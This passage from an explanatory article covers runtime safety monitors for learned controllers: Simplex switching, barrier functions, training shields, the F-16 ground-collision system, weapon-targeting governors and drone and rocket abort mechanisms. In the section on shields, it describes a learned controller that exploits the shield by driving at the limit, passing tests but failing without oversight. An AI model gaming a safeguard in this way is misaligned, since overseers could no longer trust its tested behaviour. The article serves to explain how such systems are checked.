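Most real machines have too many variables for such a short formula. Designers can compute the safe set in advance, but the calculation soon becomes unmanageable, and the methods that do work often give a set much smaller than the true one, so the monitor intervenes unnecessarily. Designers can instead have the monitor simulate the fallback from the current state in every cycle. The simulated run must break no rule and must end in a condition already known to be safe, such as standing still for a car, circling at a safe height for an aeroplane, or a stable orbit for a spacecraft. This approach copes better with changing surroundings, but the forecast becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. It also checks only separate moments, so the simulated vehicle could briefly cross a limit between two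 of them.

### Braking before a boundary

Suppose an armed uncrewed vehicle is moving at 50 metres per second (180 kilometres per hour) towards the edge of the district where it is allowed to operate, and it can brake at 10 m/s². The formula gives a stopping distance of 50² / (2 × 10) = 125 metres. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the vehicle travels another 25 metres before slowing. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback at least 150 metres before the boundary.

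The monitor also needs a margin for the time between checks. If it checks ten times a second, the vehicle moves 5 metres between checks. A vehicle 152 metres away at one check will be 147 metres away at the next, which is too late, so the monitor has to switch at any reading below 155 metres. Designers commonly calculate this margin from the time between checks and the fastest rate at which the state can change, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020).

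Now suppose the road is covered in loose gravel and the vehicle can brake at only 5 m/s². The monitor switches at 150 metres, as designed. The vehicle has 125 metres left when the brakes begin to act but needs 250 metres to stop, so it crosses the boundary at about 35 metres per second and comes to rest 125 metres beyond it. The table, which leaves out the margin for the time between checks, shows that other errors have similar results.

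| What differs from the design | True distance when the monitor switches | Speed at the boundary | Distance travelled past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 m | 0 m/s | 0 m |
| Brakes deliver 5 m/s² | 150 m | 35 m/s | 125 m |
| Brakes take 1 second to respond | 150 m | 22 m/s | 25 m |
| Speed sensor reads 45 m/s | 124 m | 23 m/s | 26 m |
| Boundary is 30 m nearer than the position reading implies | 120 m | 24 m/s | 30 m |

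The vehicle is therefore guaranteed to stay inside the boundary, whatever the main controller commands, provided that it starts in the safe set and four other conditions hold. The brakes must be at least as good as the model assumes. The sensors must be accurate to within the error the designers allowed for. The monitor and the switch must work on time, and the fallback must work as tested. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from that model.

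Designers can allow for some deviation by assuming the worst case. If they assume braking of 5 m/s², the monitor switches to the fallback at 275 metres, which is enough on gravel. On a dry road, however, the fallback takes over 125 metres earlier than necessary, and each of these interventions is a false alarm. A vehicle that could measure its grip on the road could adjust the distance as it drove, but it would then depend on one more sensor.

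### Small corrections instead of a switch

In the original Simplex design, only one controller has control at a time. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) identifies abrupt handovers and the difficulty of balancing safety against performance as the design's two main problems. It proposes mixing the two controllers' commands and shifting the weights gradually. However, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that such blends are difficult to certify formally. Averaging two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. For example, if one command steers a drone left around a tower and the other steers it right, the average sends it into the tower.

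A control barrier function is another way to make small corrections. It is a function *h* of the kind above, with a limit on how fast it may fall. The usual condition is that the rate of change of *h* is at least −α*h*, where α is a positive number the designer chooses. This lets *h* fall quickly far from the edge, where it is large, but only slowly near the edge and not at all at the edge itself. In each cycle, a filter searches for the command closest to the main controller's that meets this condition. If the main controller's command already does, the filter passes it on unchanged.

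The vehicle shows how this works, if the brake delay is left out for simplicity. The distance *d* shrinks at rate *v*, and braking at rate *u* reduces the speed, so *h* changes at a rate of −*v*(1 − *u*/*a*). The condition then becomes

*u* ≥ *a*(1 − α*h*/*v*).

A vehicle travelling at 50 metres per second at a distance of 175 metres has *h* = 50. With α set to 1 per second, the filter forbids acceleration at this point but doesn't yet require braking. At the same speed and 150 metres, it requires braking of at least 5 m/s², and at 125 metres it requires the full 10 m/s². A vehicle under this filter would start slowing early and would not normally reach the last of these states.

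Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier functions change commands smoothly and interfere as little as possible. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction*, however, cites chattering, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands, as a reason to prefer Simplex on machines with limited computing power. Neither method protects against a wrong braking value *a*. The filter uses the same *a* as the monitor, so it would also start braking too late on gravel.

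### The F-16's ground collision system

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student could not respond to the automatic cockpit warning of "altitude, altitude" or to his instructor, who radioed three times from another aircraft telling him to recover. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It had been falling about 3,000 feet every three seconds.

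Auto GCAS is a supervisory controller with a human pilot as the main controller. It predicts collisions by combining precise navigation, aircraft performance data and a digital terrain map, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the developers. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that the recovery begins when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The fallback is always a roll to wings-level followed by a 5 g pull, and the pilot can override it.

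Fighter pilots often fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so a system that intervened early would get in their way and they might turn it off. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* states part of this as a rule that the system should activate only when it has to. In practice it waits until almost the last moment. The first pilot it saved was making a steep strafing attack, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the system pulled him out a fraction of a second before impact. Intervening this late reduces false alarms but leaves little room for error in the map or navigation.

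Engineers developed early versions of the software in the 1990s, but these had problems with their data, and a redesign followed between 2003 and 2010, according to Asia Times. Air Combat Command, which runs most of the Air Force's fighter units, says the Air Force approved the software after research concluded that every dollar spent on it would preserve $65 in aircraft purchases. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014.

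The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the highest official count, crediting the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then. The laboratory's earlier count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. One of the aircraft had two people on board. Lockheed Martin claims 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, figures the head of its Israeli branch repeated in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Safety Center reviews each claimed save, which can take up to three months, so an official count can lag behind the maker's.

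These figures are good evidence that the system works in real emergencies. They do not give a failure rate, which would also require the number of crashes that the system should have prevented but didn't. The Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes, but this describes its capability rather than its record in service. The armed forces are confident enough in the system to extend its use. The F-35 received it in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will install it on two more types of jet.

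Auto GCAS also solves an unusually easy problem. The ground does not move, good maps of it exist, and engineers know from decades of flying how an F-16 responds to its controls. Pulling up is nearly always the right response, but it could cause a mid-air collision if another aircraft is directly above. Lockheed Martin and the US government built a second system to prevent mid-air collisions and combined it with the first. A system with several limits needs a fallback that stays within all of them at once, and there may be states with no such fallback.

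Human pilots want to stay alive and mostly keep well away from the limit, so the monitor's model of the aircraft rarely has to be exact. A learned controller whose training rewarded only speed or hits may fly along the limit for most of a mission, so a small error in the model is far more likely to matter.

### AI pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 whose computers can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA, the American military's research agency, used it to test AI pilots in its Air Combat Evolution programme. AI software first flew the jet in December 2022. In September 2023 the AI-flown jet fought mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

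Two safeguards limited what the AI could do. Software on the aircraft checked its behaviour against preset limits and would disconnect the experimental controls if it exceeded one. Safety pilots on board could also switch the AI off and fly the jet with its normal controls. DARPA said the pilots did not have to switch it off during the dogfights.

This is largely a Simplex design with a trained person as the fallback, and it served the purpose engineers invented Simplex for. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Re-verifying all of it to the usual standard after each change would have taken far longer. But the design worked partly because someone was in the cockpit. An uncrewed drone needs a fallback that can recover it without a pilot, and these flights do not show how well one would perform.

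### The aviation standard

The standards body ASTM International issued F3269 for uncrewed aircraft in 2017 and widened it in 2021 to cover aircraft systems in general. The standard describes how to use runtime assurance to keep a "complex function", such as a learned controller, within safe bounds. As in Simplex, the main parts are a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. An input manager also checks incoming data before the monitor uses it, which addresses the sensor errors in the braking example. The standard gives developers and regulators a common method, but following it does not certify an aircraft.

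Commercial aviation requires that a catastrophic failure occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a learned controller issues a dangerous command once in every 1,000 hours, the safeguard can miss no more than roughly one dangerous command in a million to meet that standard. If the controller were a hundred times better, the safeguard could miss one in 10,000. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly describe runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, not as a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

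### Shields for controllers that learn

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller receives a numerical reward or penalty for each action and adjusts itself to increase its reward. On a real vehicle, some of those trials would end in crashes. Researchers can reduce the danger by penalising risky behaviour, but the controller still has to take some risks before it learns to avoid them. They can also put a runtime safeguard, called a shield, around the controller during training.

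A shield can act before or after the controller chooses an action. If it acts before, it removes the unsafe actions so that the controller can choose only safe ones. For the vehicle 150 metres from its boundary, the shield would remove "accelerate" and "coast" and leave "brake". If it acts after, the controller can propose any action, and the shield replaces unsafe ones. The researchers then have to decide whether to penalise the controller for unsafe proposals. If they don't, it may learn to drive at the boundary at full speed and leave the braking to the shield. Such a controller could perform well in tests but cross the boundary the first time it ran without the shield, or with a shield whose model was wrong.

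Recent engineering work has concentrated on the switching rule and the fallback. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* applies the design to deep-learning controllers in two systems, and the switching rule has to be tailored to each. *Towards Safe Path Tracking* uses a monitor that checks both the vehicle's state and the main controller's proposed action, so it can reject a bad command before the vehicle is in danger. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* considers designs with several possible fallbacks, which can reduce needless interventions because one fallback may be able to recover from a state that another cannot. The paper concludes that the switching rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the region from which a fallback can recover, and better training of the main controller does not enlarge that region.

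All of these designs also need a reliable measurement of the state. If the monitor gets the distance to an obstacle from the same neural network that steers the vehicle, one misread image can cause errors in both. Separate instruments for speed, height and position avoid this problem, but no such instrument exists for a target's identity, and nobody can write down a function *h* for it.

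## Algorithms that decide whether a weapon may fire

Instruments can measure a drone's height and position, but software has to infer whether the vehicle below is a lawful target. That depends on what the vehicle is, who is using it and who else is nearby. To infer this, a supervisory algorithm usually needs the same kind of learned perception as the system it supervises. If that perception labels an ambulance as an armoured vehicle, a supervisor that relies on the label will not detect the error.

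Some researchers have tried to write the laws of war as rules that software applies before a weapon fires. Others have built monitors that estimate when a learned model's output is unreliable. The rules need the monitors, because software cannot apply a ban on attacking hospitals to a hospital it does not recognise.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues designed the best-known set of such rules in 2009, with funding from the US Army. They named it the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within its speed limits. As in runtime assurance, it sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. It works in six steps:

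1. **Inputs.** The governor receives the proposed attack, the perception system's label for each object with a certainty score, the boundaries of the permitted attack zones and any outside intelligence.
2. **Evidence.** It turns these inputs into statements such as "the target is inside the zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". A target counts as identified only if its certainty score passes a threshold that people set before the mission.
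3. **Prohibitions.** It tests the statements against every active prohibition, and a single violation blocks the attack.
4. **Orders.** An attack that violates no prohibition still needs a positive reason. At least one active order, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", has to call for it.
5. **Collateral harm.** The governor searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. It blocks the attack if even the best combination would do more harm than the target's assigned importance allows.
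6. **Fire or suppression.** If the attack passes every test, the drone may fire. Otherwise a software gate suppresses the shot, the drone resumes its mission, and the planning software receives the reason.

The prohibitions from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires permission from two people. The rules for a single mission go into short-term memory.

Arkin's team built a prototype of the governor and ran it on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside an attack zone. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because its settings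 permitted a low level of collateral harm for a target of that importance.

The simulation tested the logic but not the perception, which the designers assumed would become accurate enough. Arkin has acknowledged that in the confusion of battle even humans struggle to tell whether a target is legitimate, though he expected future robots to do better.

Gaps in perception also affect the steps differently. The drone holds fire if its software cannot identify a target, because no order then applies. But if the software overlooks a hospital, the governor never receives the statement "the target is near a medical facility", and the prohibition has no effect. The mission map will show a permanent hospital but may not show a field hospital that opened the day before.

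*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) added a prototype "responsibility advisor" and discussed what happens when operators override the system. No public evidence shows that an armed force adopted either program. Arkin told the technology writer Hyman that he received little or no feedback after handing in the project. He later told Robohub that his group was using a version of the governor in health care.

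### The codified-key protocol

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objected in *Humanitarian Algorithms* that the ethical governor only suppresses attacks that other software has already chosen. He thought the governor might also block many lawful attacks. He proposed keeping the weapon locked until the target's own characteristics supply the key.

Each time the sensors detect a target, the software compiles a time-stamped record. It states whether the target is hostile, friendly, neutral or undetermined, whether it is a combatant, and what else is nearby. This record, the codified key, goes to 14 switching rules and a command module. If the key triggers more than one rule, the command module treats this as a "key clash", cancels any action not yet carried out and waits for a new key. The two designs handle the main cases as follows:

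| Situation | Ethical governor | Codified-key protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Orders call for the attack and nothing forbids it | Chooses the least harmful weapon and position, then permits fire | Carries out a pre-programmed attack |
| Nothing forbids the attack, but no order calls for it | Holds fire | Invites a human operator to carry out the attack |
| A rule forbids the attack | Suppresses fire | Prevents the attack |
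| The target surrenders | Treats the target as a non-combatant and asks friendly forces to take a prisoner | Tracks the target without attacking |
| The weapon is in flight when the mistake becomes apparent | Not covered, because the check comes before release | Aborts the attack |

Musandu gives the example of a mistaken attack in which a missile is already flying towards what looked like a man planting a roadside bomb but is actually a toddler playing marbles. The missile can abort only if the protocol is installed on board, and Musandu recommends installing it on both the missile and the drone.

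Musandu supplied no code and reported no simulation, and the rules have problems that a simulation would probably have exposed. One rule disarms a weapon that can no longer move, while another destroys it. Read literally, both rules apply to a stranded drone, so the command module cancels both, and the next key produces the same conflict. Another rule lets a weapon attack after learning from observation that a target is hostile. This is hard to reconcile with Musandu's warning that unsupervised learning should restrain lethal action but never start it.

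### Confidence thresholds

Both designs depend on the label the perception software gives an object. The simplest check on that label is a confidence threshold, which lets the weapon act only if the classifier's score is high enough.

A typical classifier divides a total score of 100 per cent among the classes it was trained on. If those are tanks, military trucks and artillery, their scores add up to 100 per cent even when the camera is pointing at a combine harvester. A high score therefore means that one class fits better than the others, and the fit may still be poor.

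Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, trained a classifier on 50 types of aircraft and tested it on those and 50 others. Of the pictures of unfamiliar aircraft for which the classifier was at least 90 per cent confident, an ordinary threshold method accepted 87 per cent as familiar types. With an older, weaker image model the share was 48 per cent, so better image recognition had made this particular error more common. The researchers also tested a method that compares each picture with training examples of the class the classifier has chosen. This method reduced the share to 7 per cent, but it also rejected about 70 per cent of the familiar aircraft.

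Thresholds did better in *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026), which tested civilian traffic software on images from a new setting. The software declined to classify 25 per cent of minivans, up from 2.4 per cent, and wrong labels accounted for little of the drop in performance. Minivans had been in the training data, unlike the unfamiliar aircraft. A threshold seems to help when a familiar object is hard to recognise, but much less when an unfamiliar object closely resembles a familiar one. A civilian lorry of the same model as an army's would be a difficult case.

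Object-detection software may also ignore an unknown object altogether, as *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out. The object then won't be targeted, but it will be missing from any estimate of collateral harm.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Algorithms can fail to recognise even familiar targets when the surroundings change. MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles from the late 1990s, is still a standard test, and many algorithms score close to 100 per cent on it. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing the background reduced a classifier's accuracy from 98 to 33 per cent. Hiding the vehicle instead reduced it to 27 per cent, so the classifier relied on the ground almost as much as on the vehicle. The 2026 paper reproduced the effect with a modern network. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) also argues that high scores under MSTAR's ideal conditions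 do not show that the problem is solved.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports an even larger drop for one method of finding small targets in infrared images. The score measures how well the detected area overlaps the real target, with 1 as a perfect match. The method scored between 0.29 and 0.61 on three common datasets, but 0.001 on satellite images of ships.

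According to ARI, an American advocacy group, the image recognition in the Pentagon's Maven system had been trained on data from Afghanistan and was of little use at first in the war in Ukraine. Maven's developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

Monitors for unfamiliar inputs are meant to reject unfamiliar images before the weapon acts on them. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on software that finds runways for landing aircraft. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the operating envelope. The second compared each image's brightness, colour saturation and level of detail with those of the training images. The third checked whether the model's internal values resembled those from its correct detections.

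The runway software made errors on about 20 per cent of 2,212 synthetic test images. Together the monitors caught 48 per cent of these errors, but they also rejected 39 per cent of the images the software had handled correctly. Only about 24 per cent of their rejections were justified.

Dario and colleagues then degraded the images and repeated the test without the position monitor, which cannot detect fog or a faulty camera. The rates below are calculated from their published figures.

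| Image condition | Images with errors | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20% | 35% | 25% |
| Light fog | 24% | 48% | 46% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 97% | 95% |
| Moderate frosted blur | 39% | 29% | 35% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% |

In heavy noise, the monitors caught every error by rejecting every image. A weapon with these monitors would not fire, which is safe if the shot can wait. The blurred images are more worrying, because the software made almost twice as many errors as usual and the monitors missed 71 per cent of them. The tests used one small model and simulated runways, so the exact rates would not carry over to weapons. Dario and colleagues nonetheless concluded that such monitors reject too many good results for safety-critical use.

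### Other sensors and late aborts

A second sensor can catch some of a camera's errors. A thermal camera, for example, might show that an apparent tank has no engine heat and is probably a decoy. If two sensors each misidentify one object in 100 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one object in 10,000. If the second sensor is also wrong in a tenth of the cases where the first is wrong, both will be wrong about one in 1,000. Smoke or a decoy with a heater inside can affect both sensors at once. Two sensors may also correctly identify a pickup truck without showing whether its driver is a combatant.

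The weapon can also keep checking after launch and abort if the scene changes. Monitors can check for object labels that change between video frames or for objects that suddenly disappear. Dario and colleagues describe these consistency checks but did not test them.

The time available for an abort is limited. For example, a missile that flies at 250 metres per second and needs three seconds to steer to empty ground can no longer avoid the target area once it is within 750 metres. If a child runs into the road when the missile is 500 metres away, the monitor may detect the child correctly but too late to divert the missile.

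### A hundred false aborts

Even a monitor far better than those in the runway test would produce mostly false alarms if wrong engagements were rare. Suppose a weapon proposes 10,000 engagements and 10 of them are wrong. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones but also stops 1 per cent of the right ones.

| | Monitor aborts | Monitor allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong engagements | 9 | 1 |
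| 9,990 right engagements | about 100 | about 9,890 |

The monitor prevents nine of the ten wrong engagements, but only 9 of its roughly 109 aborts, or about 8 per cent, are correct. A crew might never learn which aborts were correct. If the crew lost patience and switched the monitor off, all ten wrong engagements would go ahead.

For half of its aborts to be correct, the monitor could stop only about one in 1,100 correct engagements. At the rates from the runway test with all three monitors, it would stop about five wrong engagements and about 3,900 correct ones.

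Whether a hundred false aborts are acceptable depends on the consequences of each one. A drone looking for parked vehicles can circle and try again, but an air-defence battery that wrongly aborts may let a missile through.

Reviewing each abort can reduce the number of false ones. Suppose another sensor or a person overturns 90 per cent of the false aborts, but also 10 per cent of the justified ones. About 10 false aborts and 8 justified ones remain, so about 45 per cent of the remaining aborts are justified. The review takes time and allows roughly one more wrong engagement. The ethical governor's design includes a similar option, which lets a drone manoeuvre for a better view of an uncertain target before it decides.

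### Whether software can apply the law

Even with better perception, an algorithm would have to judge proportionality. The law of war forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but it gives no formula for that comparison. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of autonomous weapons and concluded that attempts to translate humanitarian law and rules of engagement into software had mostly failed. It found no practical method for imitating the qualitative judgement that proportionality requires.

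The ethical governor uses a table to decide whether collateral harm is proportionate. People rate the target's importance from 1 to 5, and the table sets the acceptable harm for each rating. A target rated 2 justifies low harm but not medium harm, while a target rated 5 justifies high harm, which has no upper limit. The designers described these values as hypothetical. A military lawyer could write better ones, but would still have to choose them before the mission, without knowing who would be present. If a targeted convoy turned out to be retreating, its rating would stay the same until a person changed it. The governor can therefore enforce a human's earlier judgement about proportionality, but it cannot make a new one. Musandu leaves military necessity and the overall proportionality of an operation to the people who deploy the weapon.

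A rule about surrender is easier to write, and both designs include one, but surrender is hard to recognise. Soldiers may raise their hands, wave a cloth or climb out of a vehicle, and any of these can look like something else from the air. In Musandu's version, the weapon demands surrender and watches for compliance. Engineers could test this more easily, but it would not protect anyone who could not hear the demand or was too badly wounded to comply.

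Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that a weapon does not need general legal judgement if its task is narrow enough. Arkin compares the robot to a soldier, who receives a mission and may use lethal force only in support of it. Commanders can further restrict a weapon to one class of target, one area and a short period. ARI notes that armed forces have used autonomous functions in this way for decades. The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, and the Patriot air-defence system follow fixed if-then rules that engineers can trace after an accident.

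This reply is persuasive for a gun that shoots down missiles over open water, because radar can measure a missile's speed and course, a missile cannot surrender, and there are usually few civilians nearby. But narrow limits do not remove the risk of misidentification, as the Patriot and Gettysburg incidents showed.

The reply is much weaker on land. A tank crew that climbs out to surrender is still beside a permitted target, in the permitted area and at the permitted time. A commander's assessment that an area is free of civilians also goes out of date, since a person walking at 5 kilometres per hour can cover 30 kilometres during a six-hour order. Colijn and Podar (2025) point out in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the classifier can become outdated over a longer war, for instance when an army changes its uniforms.

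ARI warns that newer, learned systems are intended for a much wider range of settings than older ones, including ground operations and cities. Software can still enforce fixed bans in these settings, such as a ban on firing near any hospital on the map, and apply a limit on civilian harm that a commander set in advance. It cannot determine whether that limit is still reasonable when a bus stops beside the target, so someone with a current view of the street has to decide.

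## Stopping a system that is already running

A person who sees a bus pull up beside the target can prevent the attack only if the weapon still responds to commands, and many weapons do not. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, gave Schneider an example in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Since the 1980s, pilots have been able to launch a missile at a suspected enemy radar. The missile then switches on its own seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody controls the missile after launch, even if the radar is on top of a school.

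Weapons that can stop mid-mission use at least one of the mechanisms below. The table orders them by how much they depend on things outside the weapon, from most to least.

| Mechanism | Trigger | Action | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded abort | An operator sends a radio command | The weapon breaks off, lands or destroys itself | Jamming, distance or terrain blocks the command |
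| Limit checked on board | A position, heading or time passes a preset value | The weapon turns back, shuts down or destroys itself | The reading is wrong |
| Lost-link response | No valid signal arrives for a set time | The drone returns, lands or circles | An enemy triggers it on purpose |
| Self-destruction or self-deactivation | A timer runs out or a battery dies | The weapon explodes or becomes inert | The mechanism does not work and leaves a live munition |

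### Commands by radio

An abort command, like a kill command for a captured tank, works only if it reaches the weapon. Repeating the command helps against brief interference. If each transmission has an independent 30 per cent chance of getting through, ten transmissions give a 97 per cent chance that at least one arrives. If a jammer stays on, the chances are no longer independent, and whatever blocks the first transmission will probably block the rest.

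Designers can instead make the drone continue only while it receives a signal, similar to the renewal codes proposed for exported tanks. Many emergency shutdown systems in industrial plants work this way, but on a battlefield an enemy can stop the drone by jamming the signal.

An enemy can also imitate the operator. The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* describes a Ukrainian jamming unit that has sent false commands to Russian drones. For a time, the unit used a command that told a drone to reconnect to its operator. The drone dropped its connection, failed to make a new one and fell to the ground. An abort command that anyone could forge would be at least as useful to an enemy, so a drone has to check the signature on an abort command, as it would on a strike order.

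Commanded aborts of space launches are publicly documented. A large rocket carries a flight termination system, typically an explosive cord that tears the rocket open if it goes off course. In the traditional design, a safety officer on the ground tracks the rocket and sends the command. The science journalist O’Callaghan described several cases in *Aerospace America* in 2023. In one, from August 1998, a short circuit disrupted the guidance computer of a Titan IV about 40 seconds after launch from Florida, and officers destroyed the rocket at 45 seconds.

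In May 2017, controllers lost contact with Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket four minutes into its flight. A safety officer ended the flight at a height of 224 kilometres. The company later traced the loss of data to a programming error in equipment on the ground. The false alarm was understandable, because an officer without data cannot tell a healthy rocket from one heading for a town.

Someone also has to be willing to send the command. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B veered off course immediately after launch and crashed near a village. The Chinese government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggest hundreds. Wayne Eleazer, a retired American officer, told O'Callaghan that the rocket had a termination system, but that China decided not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

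### Limits checked on board

In October 1944 the American submarine USS Tang fired its last torpedo at a Japanese ship. The torpedo circled back and struck the submarine's stern, and only nine of the 87 men on board survived. No radio command could have reached the torpedo underwater, and the crew had only seconds to react.

Later torpedoes carry a device to stop such circular runs. It compares the torpedo's heading with its heading at launch and shuts the torpedo down if it has turned too far back towards the submarine. The device fails if its heading reading is wrong. If it uses the same gyroscope that steers the torpedo, one fault can both cause the circle and stop the device from detecting it, so a separate sensor is safer. The limit also prevents a homing torpedo from following a ship that moves behind the submarine.

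Rocket engineers have also moved the decision to end a flight onto the rocket. They write the rules before launch, and an onboard computer ends the flight if the rocket breaks one. People still decide whether the area is clear and whether to launch. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System* reported the first use of such a system, on a Falcon 9 launched on 19 February 2017. NASA tested its own version on eight "shadow" flights, in which the software did not control the termination explosives, before relying on it in December 2019.

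The main advantage of an autonomous system is speed. A NASA official told O'Callaghan that it needs milliseconds to decide, while a human operator typically takes three to five seconds. A rocket moving at 2 kilometres per second travels 6 to 10 kilometres in that time. The onboard system also keeps working after the rocket passes over the horizon, where ground antennas can no longer receive its data.

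A correct destruct command may not stop a rocket quickly if the explosives are too weak. In April 2023, SpaceX's Starship began to tumble during its first full test flight. According to the company, the autonomous system issued a destruct command and all the detonators fired. The rocket still stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds, until the atmosphere helped tear it apart. Elon Musk, the company's head, said the rocket needed a much longer explosive cord. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico, but the same delay just after launch could have killed spectators.

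These systems operate in easier conditions than a weapon does. A rocket follows a planned path, usually over sea or land that officials have cleared, and nobody is trying to falsify its position. An attack drone may have no fixed path, and breaking it up over a town could kill people below.

A drone also needs an accurate position estimate to stay inside its permitted district. If an enemy jams its satellite signals, the usual backup is inertial navigation, which estimates position from the drone's own measurements of its motion. Small errors accumulate, so if the speed estimate is off by 1 metre per second, the position estimate is off by 1.2 kilometres after 20 minutes. The designer therefore has to set the limit 1.2 kilometres inside the real boundary or end the mission sooner.

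Navigation by camera could reduce this error. Murdoch (2026) reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia's long-range Geran drones, its version of the Iranian Shahed, can steer by stored images of the terrain. Russia adopted the technique to get past Ukrainian jamming, but the same equipment could detect that a drone had left its permitted area. The technique has trouble with bad weather, poor visibility and changes in the terrain (Fakti.bg, *New Russian technology poses a serious challenge for Ukraine*), which can be extensive after months of shelling.

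### When the link is lost

A designer has to decide in advance what a drone will do when its radio link fails. Civilian drones commonly fly home or land. The Kyiv Independent reports that some Russian drones continue, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. Secret's unit exploits this by jamming a drone until it turns back, then stopping until it resumes its course. By repeating this, the unit can keep the drone in one place until its fuel runs out.

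The lost-link response worked as a safeguard here, since the drone did not attack without its operator, but Russia lost the drone. An army facing heavy jamming would lose many drones this way. Suppose jamming cuts the link to 70 of 100 attack drones. If all 70 turn back or land, 30 attacks remain. If onboard software lets 60 of the 70 finish their attacks, 90 remain. Few commanders would accept a third as many attacks to keep a working abort.

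Some designers let a weapon do more than finish an attack that an operator began. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, a defence technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said that a Shahed's standard program is to search for a target until it runs out of fuel if it loses remote guidance. As in the Soviet Perimeter system, a lost connection leads towards an attack, but the Shahed has no duty officer who can prevent it.

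On 2 December 2026 Russia sent 29 jet-powered drones against Kyiv and its suburbs. Beskrestnov said Russia had used a different program that day. Ukrainian jammers had blocked satellite navigation and radio control, and the drones were attacking essentially "anywhere" on their own guidance. Kyiv's mayor reported nine people killed and 47 injured. Fakti.bg gives a later count of 13 killed over that day and the next.

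Russian officials blamed Ukrainian jamming for drones that fell on civilian targets. Beskrestnov called this false, because the drone's height is determined by its own altimeter, which jammers cannot disable. His statements are compatible if jamming changed where the drones went without bringing them down. In *New technologies in Russian drones*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, he also said that specialists need to investigate each crash separately. Until they do, nobody can say how many of the deaths resulted from lost guidance. Even if jamming redirected some drones, Russia chose to send weapons that keep attacking over a city after losing guidance.

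### Finishing the attack without an operator

A narrower form of autonomy leaves the choice of target to a person and automates only the end of the flight. In El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes a function called target lock, which many Ukrainian drones have. The operator marks a target on the video feed, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it. If the link fails, the drone continues to the target.

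Operators often lose the signal shortly before impact, through jamming or for other reasons. The Hornet attack drone, for example, communicates through Starlink satellites and can lose contact when a steep dive points its antenna away from them. Ukraine has said that some of the drones in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, continued to their targets autonomously after losing contact. Horowitz told Schneider that such autonomy becomes "an absolute necessity" for armies that face heavy jamming.

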